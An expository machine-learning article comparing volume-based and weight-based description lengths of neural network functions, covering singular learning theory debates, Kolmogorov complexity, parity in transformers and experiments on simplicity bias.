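If n members of the fibre have codewords, the sum is at most n times its largest term, so the volume code length is at most log₂ n bits shorter than the shortest codeword. The saving is that large only if all n codewords have the same length. For example, a function with 1,024 settings at 10 bits each has a volume code length of zero, which saves 10 bits. If one setting takes 10 bits and the other 1,023 take 30 bits each, the saving is about 0.001 bits.

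A uniform prior gives every setting the same code length, so volume has its greatest advantage over a single weight vector under that prior. But Alice and Bob don't have to use a code based on it, and the inequality applies only if both lengths come from the same code.

In the earlier example, the target function needs ten of the network's 1,000 hidden units. With 4 bits for every weight, the function's volume code length was at most about 7,900 bits. A different code could start with the number of units in use, which takes about 10 bits, and then list only those units' weights. Bob would set all the other weights to zero. The ten units' weights take 4,040 bits, so sending one weight vector with this code takes about 4,050 bits, roughly half the upper bound on the volume code length.

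Under the new code, counting every codeword for the function by volume gives a description length only slightly shorter than that of a single codeword. Alice can list the ten units in any order, so the same function has 10! equally long codewords, which saves log₂(10!) ≈ 22 bits. She could also declare eleven units and leave one dead. The extra unit takes 404 bits, of which 400 can have any value. Counting all such codewords, with any number of dead units, saves only about one more bit.

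| Code | Shortest weight code length | Volume code length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits for every weight | 404,000 bits | at most about 7,900 bits |
| Number of units first | about 4,050 bits | at most about 4,027 bits |

With this code, a learner also doesn't have to know the right width in advance. Specifying the width adds only about 70 training examples to the roughly 28,000 that the standard bound required for a learner who already knew it.

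### Finding the short vector

These figures assume that someone has found the ten-unit network. Training a network with 1,000 units may spread the function over all of them, leaving no dead units to remove. Many other weight vectors in the fibre have much longer codewords, so Alice has to find one of the few with short codewords.

Qiu and colleagues give an example in which a short description clearly exists but ordinary compression misses it. Suppose a network with billions of weights starts from random values and trains on only a few examples. Bob could reproduce it from the random seed, the examples and the training procedure. But the final weights usually contain few zeros, their matrices don't reduce to products of smaller ones, and one can round them only so coarsely. Someone with only the weights would probably conclude that the network needs a long description.

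Volume includes all equivalent settings, even if no one knows why they are equivalent. This matters for deep ReLU networks, where Grillo and Montúfar found flat directions other than those from rescaling at settings that no narrower network could replace. Removing units would not help at those settings, but the flat directions still add to the volume.

In theory, a code for single weight vectors can benefit from the same redundancy. Suppose Alice and Bob use a shared seed to generate a long list of weight settings drawn from the prior. Alice sends the position of the first setting that computes her function. If the function has probability p, this position is 1/p on average, so sending it takes roughly −log₂ p bits. The position also needs a prefix code, which adds about 30 bits when the volume code length is 8,000 bits. Bob looks up the position and gets a single weight vector, without needing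 a second file.

For any prior, there is thus a code that describes one member of the fibre in only slightly more bits than the volume code length. However, finding that member is impractical, since Alice would have to test about 2^8000 settings. Requential coding uses the same idea but divides the search into many steps, and at the best code lengths even these steps take too long to carry out.

The choice between the two lengths therefore depends on which codes are available and what the length is for. Proving a guarantee for a particular network requires an upper limit on its description length, and at present weight codes are the practical way to get one for a large network. If a good code already removes most of the redundancy, including the other weight vectors in the fibre changes the length little. Volume matters most when a wide network predicts well but nobody has found a short description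 of its weights. It can then account for redundancy that the available codes miss, if it can be estimated reliably.

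## Why neither may measure the simplicity of the function

The constant function 1 seems simpler than x⁴, whatever machine computes them. If simplicity is a property of the function in this way, a measure of it should not change when someone rewrites the network without changing the functions it can compute. But volume code lengths and weight code lengths can both change under such a rewrite.

### One set of functions, two networks

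Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, gives an example with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

Suppose the only training example is f(1) = 1. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and 1 is the natural guess. But x⁴ has more volume if the constant term is a product of five weights and the coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight. The product is close to zero whenever any one of its weights is small enough, but it equals 1 only when all five have the right sizes together. If the weights are uniform between −2 and 2, and each coefficient may be off by up to 0.01, x⁴ has about 51 times the volume of 1, so its volume code length is 5.7 bits shorter. A weight code that uses bits only for nonzero weights also gives x⁴ a shorter code, because x⁴ needs one nonzero weight and the constant 1 needs five.

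A second network could instead use a single weight for the constant term and the product of five weights for the coefficient of x⁴. If nothing limits the size of the weights, this network can compute exactly the same polynomials as the first, but both preferences are reversed.

The learning coefficient λ is the exponent that determines how fast volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. If the loss is squared error on enough inputs to identify the polynomial, λ is 5/2 for all five functions, because each of the polynomial's coefficients contributes 1/2 whether or not its target is zero. Under that loss, Skalse is therefore wrong to attribute the preference for x⁴ to a lower λ. The functions differ in multiplicity, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for 1.

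A smaller network shows that Skalse's point applies to λ itself. In f(x) = u³ + bx⁴, λ is 2/3 for x⁴ and 1 for the constant function 1. In f(x) = u + b³x⁴, λ is 1 for x⁴ and 2/3 for the constant function 1.

### Programs padded with random bits

The usual candidate for a measure of the function itself is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(f). It is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed universal computer, meaning one that can simulate any other computer. Choosing a different universal computer changes K(f) by at most a constant that is the same for every function. A program for computer A also runs on computer B if we put an interpreter for A in front of it. If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits, no function's complexity on B exceeds its complexity on A by more than 5,000 bits. No algorithm can calculate K(f) in general, but the length of any program that computes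 f is an upper limit.

On a universal computer, volume is closely related to K(f). Bushnaq explains the connection through padding, as in the earlier language with an END marker. If the computer runs random bits as its program and the shortest program for f has K bits, the bits after those K can take any value, so the probability of f is at least 2^(−K).

*Levin's coding theorem* adds that all the other programs for f make little difference. Let P(f) be the total probability of every program that produces f, where f is a finite output such as a table of 128 answers. Then

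K(f) − c ≤ −log₂ P(f) ≤ K(f),

where c depends on the computer but not on f. On such a computer, the volume code length and the length of the shortest single program are equal up to a constant, and both measure simplicity in Kolmogorov's sense.

The theorem assumes that programs form a prefix code. The inequality on the right then follows from the shortest program, which has probability 2^(−K). The inequality on the left also requires a way to turn probabilities into short programs. A universal computer can run all programs side by side and add up the probability of each output as it appears. From these running totals it can build a code in which f has a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. The codeword and a fixed-length decoder together form a program for f, so K(f) cannot be much larger than −log₂ P(f).

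### The half that carries over to networks

For a neural network, P(f) is the function's share of the prior. A comment under Skalse's post shows that one half of the coding theorem still holds. We can describe f by first describing the architecture and the prior, then giving f's codeword in the code based on volume. If the weights have finite precision, this gives

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + (length of the description of the architecture and prior) + constant.

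Decoding might require trying every possible weight setting, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A function with a short volume code length is therefore simple, provided that the architecture and prior have a short description. The same is true for a short weight code length if the architecture and the code can be described briefly.

The extra terms matter in small experiments. A table of 128 answers never has a complexity much above 128 bits. If the architecture takes several hundred bits to describe, the inequality can't show which tables are more probable, so sampling experiments on such tables have to test for a preference directly.

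The other half of the theorem does not hold for networks in general. A function can have a very short program and no volume at all. For example, a program needs only a few instructions to return 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others, but no polynomial computes this function. According to the comment, polynomial models also satisfy the inequality above, although they can predict very badly. The inequality therefore can't explain why neural networks do better. A better explanation would have to show that fewer simple functions have little volume in neural networks than in polynomial models, or that the ones that do are less useful.

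### A bound on prediction error

Bushnaq proves a result about volume and prediction that does not require volume to favour simple functions. A learner receives inputs one at a time and gives a probability for each yes-or-no label before seeing it. It starts with a uniform prior over a box of weight settings. After each label, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of settings that predicted the label well and lower that of the others. Its predictions are averages over all the settings.

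Choose any weight setting w* as a reference, and any tolerance ε. Let V be the share of the prior on settings whose log₂ probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε for every possible input and label. If we measure losses in bits, then after N labels

(learner's total loss) ≤ (total loss of w*) + Nε − log₂ V.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Multiply the probabilities that the learner gave to the N labels. By Bayes' rule, the product equals the average, over the prior, of the probability that each weight setting gives to the whole sequence.
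2. Drop every setting outside the region around w* that defines V. This can only lower the average.
3. Inside the region, a setting gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability that w* gives it. For the whole sequence, the factor is at least 2^(−Nε).
4. The learner's product is therefore at least V · 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives to the sequence. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm gives the bound.

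The inputs can come from anywhere and in any order, because the proof makes no assumption about how they arise. The redundancy theorem of singular learning theory, by contrast, needs independent data from a single distribution. In exchange, Bushnaq's tolerance applies to every possible input instead of to an average. This stricter condition can only shrink the region around a correct solution, so the code length is at least as long as with an averaged tolerance. (Bushnaq's post suggests that it would tend to be shorter, which seems to be a slip.)

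In the earlier network with 1,000 hidden units, a target function that needed only ten of them had a volume code length of at most 8,000 bits. With 4-bit weights we can set ε to zero, so the learner's total loss exceeds the target function's by at most 8,000 bits, however many labels there are. Over a million labels, that averages at most 0.008 bits per label.

The bound limits only the total number of bits, though. Suppose a million outdoor photographs are followed by 1,000 indoor ones. The bound allows all 8,000 bits to fall on the indoor photographs, which is 8 bits each, while guessing by coin flip takes only 1 bit each. So the bound still holds when the data change, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions immediately after the change.

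The proof applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including both of the polynomial networks above. If the labels follow the constant function 1, the bound is looser for the network that gives that function less volume.

### Swapping the network for a computer

The same proof works for a learner that averages over programs instead of weight settings. The length of the reference program replaces −log₂ V, and there is no tolerance term. Bushnaq also limits each program's memory and running time so that a real computer could in principle do the calculation. The bound still holds if the reference program fits within these limits.

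Bushnaq then asks how much a learner would lose by using one kind of model in place of the other, and states two conjectures.

The first replaces the network with a computer. For any weight setting w*, the learner that averages over programs would have a total loss no greater than the sum of w*'s total loss, w*'s volume code length, the length of a program that simulates the architecture, and small terms for tolerance and rounding. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network to any desired precision.

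The second replaces the computer with a network. For any program, the network learner's total loss would be at most the sum of the program's loss, the program's length, a term for setting up the computer inside the network's weights, and a tolerance term. This would supply much of what is missing from the coding theorem for networks, since the network could learn short programs with little added loss.

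Bushnaq doubts the second conjecture for architectures in general, because many can't simulate a computer. It might hold for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, or for transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq at first expected the ability to simulate a computer to be enough, but could not complete a proof for transformers. The difficulty was stopping unused weights from interfering with the computation, whatever their values. The attempted proofs kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1.

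A multiplicative factor is a more serious problem than an additive constant. An interpreter adds the same 5,000 bits to every program, but a factor of 2 adds 5,000 bits to a 5,000-bit program and a million bits to a million-bit program.

On a computer, one END marker makes all the padding harmless, but a network has to silence each spare unit separately. In the earlier example with two hidden layers, silencing the spare units raised the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues from about 4,500 bits to 48,000 with plain units and 20,000 with scaled ones, so how well padding works depends on the architecture.

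If both conjectures held, replacing a computer with a network would be almost like changing programming languages.

### Complexity relative to the model

Skalse objects mainly that singular learning theory takes the parameter-function map as given. A Bayesian learner's preferences among functions that fit the data depend on that map and on the prior. The theorems hold for any map that makes the loss analytic and for almost any prior, so they cannot explain why the preferred functions are simple. The polynomial network meets the theory's assumptions and could still predict badly from a small dataset.

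Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied under the post that the learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity relative to a model. Kolmogorov complexity is the number of bits needed to specify a program on a universal computer, whereas λ measures how many more bits are needed to make an almost correct weight setting slightly more accurate in a particular network. Lau and colleagues similarly describe λ as the complexity of a class of models relative to the true distribution.

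Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more weights than it seems to need can predict well at all, which Murfet thought singular learning theory came close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular predict well on real data. Murfet accepted that the theory was far from answering the second, and Skalse replied that this shortfall was exactly the criticism.

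They still disagreed about how much the theory helps answer the second question. Murfet argued that it reduces the question to why networks trained on natural data have a low loss, a low λ and a low value of one related quantity. Skalse accepted the reduction but thought studying the parameter-function map directly was more promising. Skalse also agreed that the polynomial example is pathological, and that in neural networks a low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity. The counts for dead units support this when "simple" means needing few units.

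Another participant objected that Kolmogorov complexity is relative too, because it depends on the choice of computer. But an interpreter limits that dependence to a constant that is the same for every function. A comparable guarantee for networks would need something like Bushnaq's second conjecture.

*Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022), from a training programme for AI alignment researchers, acknowledges the same problem for measures based on volume. It distinguishes the length of a program from the bits saved when any member of a large set will do. A larger region of weight space then has a shorter description, but the post calls this argument somewhat vacuous because the network's own implicit prior defines "shorter". We would still need to find out which functions that prior favours.

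In one kind of model, λ has a proven connection with program length. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) use a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer whose programs are tables of instructions. For one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol it reads, each row specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move. They replace each definite instruction with probabilities, so that programs can vary continuously, as a network's weights do.

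With N symbols and M states, each row has N + M adjustable numbers. If some program computes the function using only r rows, Clift and colleagues prove that

λ ≤ r(N + M)/2.

This is half the number of weights in the rows that the program uses. The other rows can contain anything, just as a dead unit's incoming weights can take any value, so a function with a short program has a small λ. The theorem does not imply that a function with a small λ has a short program. Clift and colleagues also note that λ changes if the universal machine is redesigned, for instance by building in subroutines.

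Error correction is another way for a program to have a small λ. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) study the same kind of model when the machine occasionally misreads its instructions. The loss generally rises with the square of the error probability if a single misreading can change the answer, but only with the fourth power if the program still gives the right answer after any single misreading. In the second case, λ is at most a quarter of the number of weights, instead of at most half.

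Murfet and Troiani's example is a small program that checks whether a string contains the letter A, run for two steps on strings of one or two letters. Of its 30 weights, 24 allow only errors that are harmless on their own. For those 24 alone, λ is at most 6 instead of 12. Protecting a program against errors may require making it longer, so a low λ does not always mean a short program. Murfet and Troiani conclude that two algorithms for the same function can have different geometries. The local value of λ therefore depends on both the function and how a weight setting computes it.

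### Parity in transformers

Parity is a good test of whether volume follows program length. The function determines whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. A short program can compute it for strings of any length by reading one bit at a time and storing one bit, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Recurrent networks learn parity easily, but transformers have great difficulty learning it.

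Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to *sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer. But a transformer averages information from all positions, so without a component called layer normalization, changing one of n bits changes the output at any other position by only about 1/n.

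Layer normalization divides each internal vector by its spread, which can greatly magnify small differences. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak used this to build a transformer for parity by hand, but they could not get training to find such a solution. Hahn and Rofin prove that, with fixed weights, computing parity requires more magnification as the input gets longer. A slight change to the weights then disturbs the computation.

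Their main theorem concerns how much a transformer's outputs change when its weights move a small distance in a random direction. If a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, with outputs of 1 and −1, then for any such distance, however small, the average squared change in the output is at least about 1 on long enough inputs. For comparison, replacing every output with 0 would cause an average squared change of exactly 1. Weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, because most of their close neighbours compute very different functions on long inputs.

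Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and added a little random noise to the final weights. For parity, the effect of the noise, or sharpness, grew steadily with string length. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose abruptly just as the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin measured sharpness at a fixed noise level and did not estimate λ.

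*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a result about volume. They draw all the weights at random from a bounded region and count an answer only if the output is at least a fixed distance above or below zero. With probability 1, a transformer with width D and L layers has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of every sufficiently large length N for which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such strings, so the settings that compute it at all lengths have zero volume. Allowing a tolerance doesn't make the volume positive, because the result already covers any output beyond the fixed distance.

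| Function of N bits | Average sensitivity | Strings where no single flip changes the answer | Volume, counting all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | N | none | zero |
| First bit | 1 | none | zero |
| Majority (more ones than zeros) | proportional to √N | nearly all, when N is large | positive, by conjecture |

The function that returns the first bit has an even shorter program than parity, and its average sensitivity is only 1. But flipping the first bit always changes the answer, so it also has zero volume and an infinite volume code length. Majority has a finite volume code length if Kövér and colleagues' conjecture about it is right.

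These results concern very long inputs. For a transformer with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the exponent in the formula is about 59. When N is below about 530, there are fewer than N^59 strings of length N, so the theorem can't apply. At moderate lengths, transformers learn the first-bit function reliably. Hahn and Rofin's theorems also cover only transformer encoders, in which every position can use the whole input, and they describe the loss around a solution, not the course of training.

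Parity supports Skalse's view that one has to study the parameter-function map, and it fits Murfet's description of complexity as relative to the model. But it also counts against Skalse's explanation of why networks predict well, which is that a function's probability is very roughly 2^(−K). For the first-bit function and parity over all lengths, K is small but the probability is zero.

Alice and Bob could agree on a weight code that gives a short codeword to a hand-built solution for parity. The corresponding prior would put some probability on that exact weight setting, so the volume under it would also be positive. But they would have chosen the code with parity in mind. The solution also depends on layer normalization without the small constant that practical transformers add to prevent division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with that constant, no weight setting can compute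 parity, or any other function whose answer keeps depending on the input, at all lengths with a fixed margin.

Parity is much easier for transformers if they can write down intermediate results. Hahn and Rofin trained one to output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays bounded however long the string is. The solutions had little sharpness even at lengths around 300. These are the step-by-step conditions under which Bushnaq thought the second conjecture might hold.

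## Whether simple functions occupy more volume

Only half of the coding theorem carries over from universal computers to networks, so a network could give a simple function very little volume. Experiments can test how often this happens. They need a network small enough that random draws of the weights repeatedly produce the same functions, so that volume can be measured by counting. They also need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the network.

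### Counting functions of seven bits

Valle Pérez and colleagues introduced the usual version of this experiment. Their network has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. The inputs can be set in 128 ways, so each function is a string of 128 binary outputs, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers checked that the network can compute almost all of them, then drew random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

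Some functions came up very often. If all functions had the same volume, even ten billion draws would almost certainly not produce any function twice. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), a pattern known as Zipf's law. The curve looked much the same for uniform and Gaussian weights of several sizes.

On this curve, the most common function has a volume code length of 6.5 bits. If the curve continues through all 2^128 functions, the rarest has one of 134.5 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can show at most the first ten orders. Rare functions that appear in the sample look more common than they are, because a function drawn once in ten billion gets an estimated probability of 10^(−10) even if its true probability is far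 lower.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) provides a partial check on this kind of extrapolation, using the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. With seven inputs and a threshold, a perceptron can compute about 8.4 billion functions. Extending the curve from random draws gave a close estimate of 7.6 billion, but the curve had to be extended much less far than for the larger network.

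### Scoring functions with a compressor

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression. It reads a string from left to right and splits it into words, ending each word as soon as it is no longer a copy of something earlier in the string. Regular strings split into few words. The Lempel-Ziv score is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For 128 answers, the logarithm is 7. The two constant strings get a score of 7 by definition.

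Applying this rule to a few functions of seven bits gives the following scores.

| Function | Its 128 answers, in numerical order of the inputs | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | all 0s | – | 7 |
| Last input | 01 repeated | 3 | 21 |
| First input | 64 0s, then 64 1s | 3 | 21 |
| Second input | 32 0s and 32 1s, repeated | 4 | 28 |
| Whether the last two inputs are equal | 1001 repeated | 4 | 28 |
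| Parity of all seven inputs | 01101001… | 13 | 91 |

In 100 million draws, all the common functions had low complexity scores. Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar patterns with other measures, including the number of operations in a short Boolean formula for the function and how often changing one input changes its output. These measures correlate with one another but don't always agree about which functions are simple.

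They also tested a convolutional network on 1,000 photographs. With so many inputs, randomly drawn weights would hardly ever produce the same full set of labels twice, so they approximated the probabilities by treating the network as infinitely wide. More probable sets of labels had a lower *critical sample ratio*, the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. This extends the result to a more realistic network, but the ratio measures how smoothly the labels vary, which is only loosely related to program length.

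### An upper bound on probability

Valle Pérez and colleagues compare their results with an upper bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018 for a wide range of input-output maps:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b).

Here P(f) is the function's share of the prior and K(f) is a computable measure of complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv score. The volume code length is therefore at least aK(f) + b bits. The bound applies to maps that have a short description and send many inputs to the same output, among other conditions. For a network, the inputs are weight settings and the outputs are functions.

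The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on the function. One rough estimate of a is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible functions, divided by the highest complexity score. For strings of 128 answers, the logarithm is 128. The highest score in a sample of 100 million random strings was about 179, so a is roughly 128/179, or 0.72. This estimate uses no information about the network's weights. It mostly converts Lempel-Ziv scores, which can exceed the 128 bits needed to write out the whole string, into a more sensible number of bits.

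The bound also doesn't imply that simple functions have more volume. Suppose every function had the same probability, 2^(−128). With a = 128/179 and b = 0, the right-hand side is at least 2^(−128) for scores up to 179, so a network with no bias toward simple functions would satisfy the bound. In the 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues make the general point that the bound predicts the direction of any bias but not whether one exists. They add that the only rigorous proof uses true Kolmogorov complexity and covers only functions for which it is large enough.

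The evidence for a bias in this network therefore comes from the counts. The bound implies that a function with a high score cannot be common, but a function with a low score can still be rare.

### Mostly zeros or mostly ones

A string with very few 1s is easy to compress, so a preference for low scores could partly be a preference for giving nearly every input the same answer. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that a simple perceptron has the latter preference. The perceptron answers 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and 0 otherwise, with no adjustable threshold. If reversing the sign of any weight leaves the prior unchanged, then every number of 1s in the output string from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 1/2^n, where n is the number of inputs.

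Mingard and colleagues prove this by drawing the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. For example, with two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, the four choices of signs produce functions with three, two, one and no 1s. They show that for any number of inputs, and almost any sizes, each choice of signs gives a different number of 1s. Since all the choices are equally likely, so are the numbers of 1s.

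With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128. The perceptron can compute seven functions with a single 1, and they share another 1/128. It can compute many more functions with about 64 ones, so each one's share is much smaller. About 10% of weight draws give a function with at most six ones or at most six zeros. Picking uniformly from all 2^128 functions would give one with a probability of about 3 × 10^(−29).

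This connects volume with the length of a logical formula. A formula can describe a lopsided function by listing the inputs that get the rarer answer. Mingard and colleagues show that, for a function of n variables, this takes fewer than 2n connectives ("and" or "or") per listed input. A function of seven variables that outputs 1 for just six inputs therefore needs fewer than 84 connectives.

The number of 1s doesn't fully explain the bias. Among functions with exactly 64 1s, the seven that the perceptron produced most often under Gaussian weights were those that return one of the inputs unchanged.

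Within such a group, a function's volume also depends on the shape of the weight distribution. A perceptron with five inputs returns its last input only if that input's weight is positive, the other four weights are negative, and the positive weight is larger than the sum of the other weights' absolute values. For weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability of this is 1/(2^5 × 5!), or 1 in 3,840, which is about three times the average for functions with sixteen 1s. With Gaussian weights, the same function is about ten times as common as the average, and its volume code length falls from 11.9 to about 10.2 bits.

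A ranked plot of probabilities can hide how the choice of weight distribution affects individual functions. For the seven-input perceptron, uniform and Gaussian weights give nearly identical curves, even though some functions are more common under one distribution than the other.

Adding layers strengthens the preference for functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s. Mingard and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without thresholds, an extra layer never makes the numbers of 0s and 1s more equal on average, as measured by entropy. In very deep networks, the two constant functions take up nearly all the volume, and large random thresholds have the same effect. A network can therefore have a very strong bias towards simple functions when nearly all its weight settings give the same output for every input.

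The coding of the inputs also matters. If they are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a threshold always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so every function it computes has equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Adding layers weakens this restriction.

### Simple functions that rarely appear

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a simple function with little volume. The network has five binary inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 32 outputs. The example is 1001 repeated eight times, which means the output is 1 only when the last two inputs are equal, whatever the other three are. This function did not appear in 100 million draws from a ten-layer tanh network, so its volume code length is probably more than 25 bits.

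The function with outputs 1001 repeated eight times, which checks whether the fourth and fifth inputs match, has a Lempel-Ziv score of 20. The function with outputs 0011 repeated eight times, which returns the fourth input, has the same score. After training on half of the 32 input combinations, the network predicted the remaining outputs well for 0011 but much less well for 1001. One plausible reason is that a single unit can return an input, while comparing two inputs takes several units. The Lempel-Ziv score does not reflect this difference.

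Parity of all five inputs was harder still, and the trained network did worse than random guessing. But with seven inputs and 100 training examples, networks learned both parity and the seven-input version of 1001.

Functions like 1001, which lie far below the upper bound, can't take up much of weight space in total. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier result that a function can lie that far below the bound only if the weight settings that produce it are unusually simple. Most weight settings are not simple, so a random draw usually gives a function close to the bound. This result limits the total probability of such functions, but it doesn't show how many simple functions are rare.

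### Large weights and chaotic networks

In ReLU networks, the size of the random weights hardly affects the bias toward simple functions. It matters more in tanh networks, because large weights can make each layer magnify small differences between inputs. After many layers, the outputs for two similar inputs are almost unrelated. Researchers call this the chaotic regime.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the bias toward simple functions while keeping the architecture fixed, by drawing the weights of a ten-layer tanh network from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. At 1, the probabilities were close to those of a ReLU network, and the bias weakened as the standard deviation rose. The 2023 version of the paper also derives that every function becomes equally probable as width, depth and weight size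 all go to infinity. With seven inputs, each function would then have a volume code length of 128 bits.

At a standard deviation of 8, the bias was still large. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, which gives them a volume code length of about 45 bits. This estimate is an extrapolation, because a probability of 3 × 10^(−14) is far too small to measure with 100 million draws. Despite the bias, nearly all the draws produced complex functions.

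The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, K. If a function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), that probability halves with each extra bit, and the two effects cancel. Random draws then produce every level of complexity about equally often, which is close to what the researchers saw at a standard deviation of 1.

If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), a function with 20 bits of complexity is still 2^90 times as probable as one with 120 bits. But there are about 2^100 times as many functions at 120 bits, so together they come up about 1,000 times as often as the 20-bit functions. A network can thus give each simple function far more volume than each complex one and still produce mostly complex functions.

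The networks with a weaker bias toward simple functions also learned less well. Mingard and colleagues trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks whose weights had a standard deviation of 8 made many more errors than those with a standard deviation of 1. They usually settled on functions more complex than the target, while the networks with smaller weights usually found simpler ones. On very complex targets, both did poorly. Larger weights and more layers also increased the errors of tanh networks on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

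This is stronger evidence than a correlation in a single network, because the researchers changed the bias and saw learning change with it. But larger weights also change where training starts, which could affect the results in other ways. Mingard and colleagues address this by predicting the complexity of the learned functions from volume and the training data alone. The predictions matched the main trends, as expected if training finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume.

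No learning method does better than guessing on inputs it hasn't seen when its performance is averaged over all 2^128 possible target functions. A bias towards simple functions therefore helps only if the functions people want to learn are mostly simple.

### Short programs that a compressor misses

The experiments provide good evidence that the most common functions are simple in small, fully connected networks with weights of ordinary size. A low Lempel-Ziv score means a string has a short description, and other measures of complexity give similar results.

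The evidence that simple functions are common is much weaker. A function with a high score can still have a short program. Parity has a very short program but scores 91, about half the maximum. The score also depends on the order of the inputs. The function that returns the second input scores 28 and the one that returns the first scores 21, but the two have exactly the same volume if the prior treats all inputs alike.

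The binary digits of π are a more extreme case. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that Lempel-Ziv compression does not measure them as simple. If a long string of these digits never appeared in random draws, the experiment would classify it as a complex function with little volume, in agreement with the upper bound. But the string is simple in Kolmogorov's sense, so it would be a counterexample to the claim that simple functions are common.

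Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that the network's bias may follow a better measure of complexity than Lempel-Ziv. Their trained network predicted some functions with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv scores better than it predicted truly random ones. But they had obtained those high-scoring functions by drawing random weights for the same network, so the network gives them relatively high volume. The network's success shows that these functions had some regularity that Lempel-Ziv missed, though it doesn't show that they had short programs.

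A better compressor would recognize more patterns, but no algorithm can recognize every string that has a short program. With Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of universal computer matters less and less as strings get longer. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Neth (2022) showing that this guarantee fails for computable approximations.

The small size of the experiment is also a problem. A program that calculates digits of π could easily be longer than one that lists 128 answers, so at this size the choice of computer can determine which functions count as simple. A function with 20 inputs has about a million answers, enough to make the difference between a short program and a list clear. But even if volume followed program length exactly, a function with a 1,000-bit program would appear only about once in 2^1000 draws, too rarely for counting to measure its volume.

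## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Randomly sampling weights can measure a function's volume only if some of the samples produce that function. For a network of practical size, researchers instead start from trained weights and measure how far the weights can move before the network's behaviour changes too much. The result depends on which changes in behaviour they allow and which of many equivalent weight vectors they start from. Measuring a region with millions of dimensions is also difficult.

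### Low loss, close predictions and the whole fibre

The loosest test of equivalence uses the training loss. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) measured the volume of the region around a trained network where the loss stays below 0.1. Weight settings that pass this test can still compute very different functions.

Huang and colleagues found such functions by "poisoning" the training. Alongside the usual loss, they rewarded the network for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. One task was to classify points arranged in a spiral called a swiss roll. Near each point they checked on the path of ordinary training, they found weights that fit the training data almost perfectly but classified fewer than 53% of new points correctly. Guessing would get 50%, and ordinary training reached 98.5%.

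For small networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, Pakman and colleagues estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. They use the Wang-Landau algorithm from physics, which takes a random walk through the weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. The algorithm adjusts the odds of each move to favour rare combinations, until the walk visits all combinations equally often. The size of the adjustment then shows how rare each combination is. The method covers the whole weight space instead of one neighbourhood, but it groups together different functions with the same accuracy.

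Scherlis and Belrose use a stricter test, usually requiring the average KL divergence from the trained network's predictions to stay below 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. This test comes much closer to picking out a single function, but only on the inputs used for the comparison.

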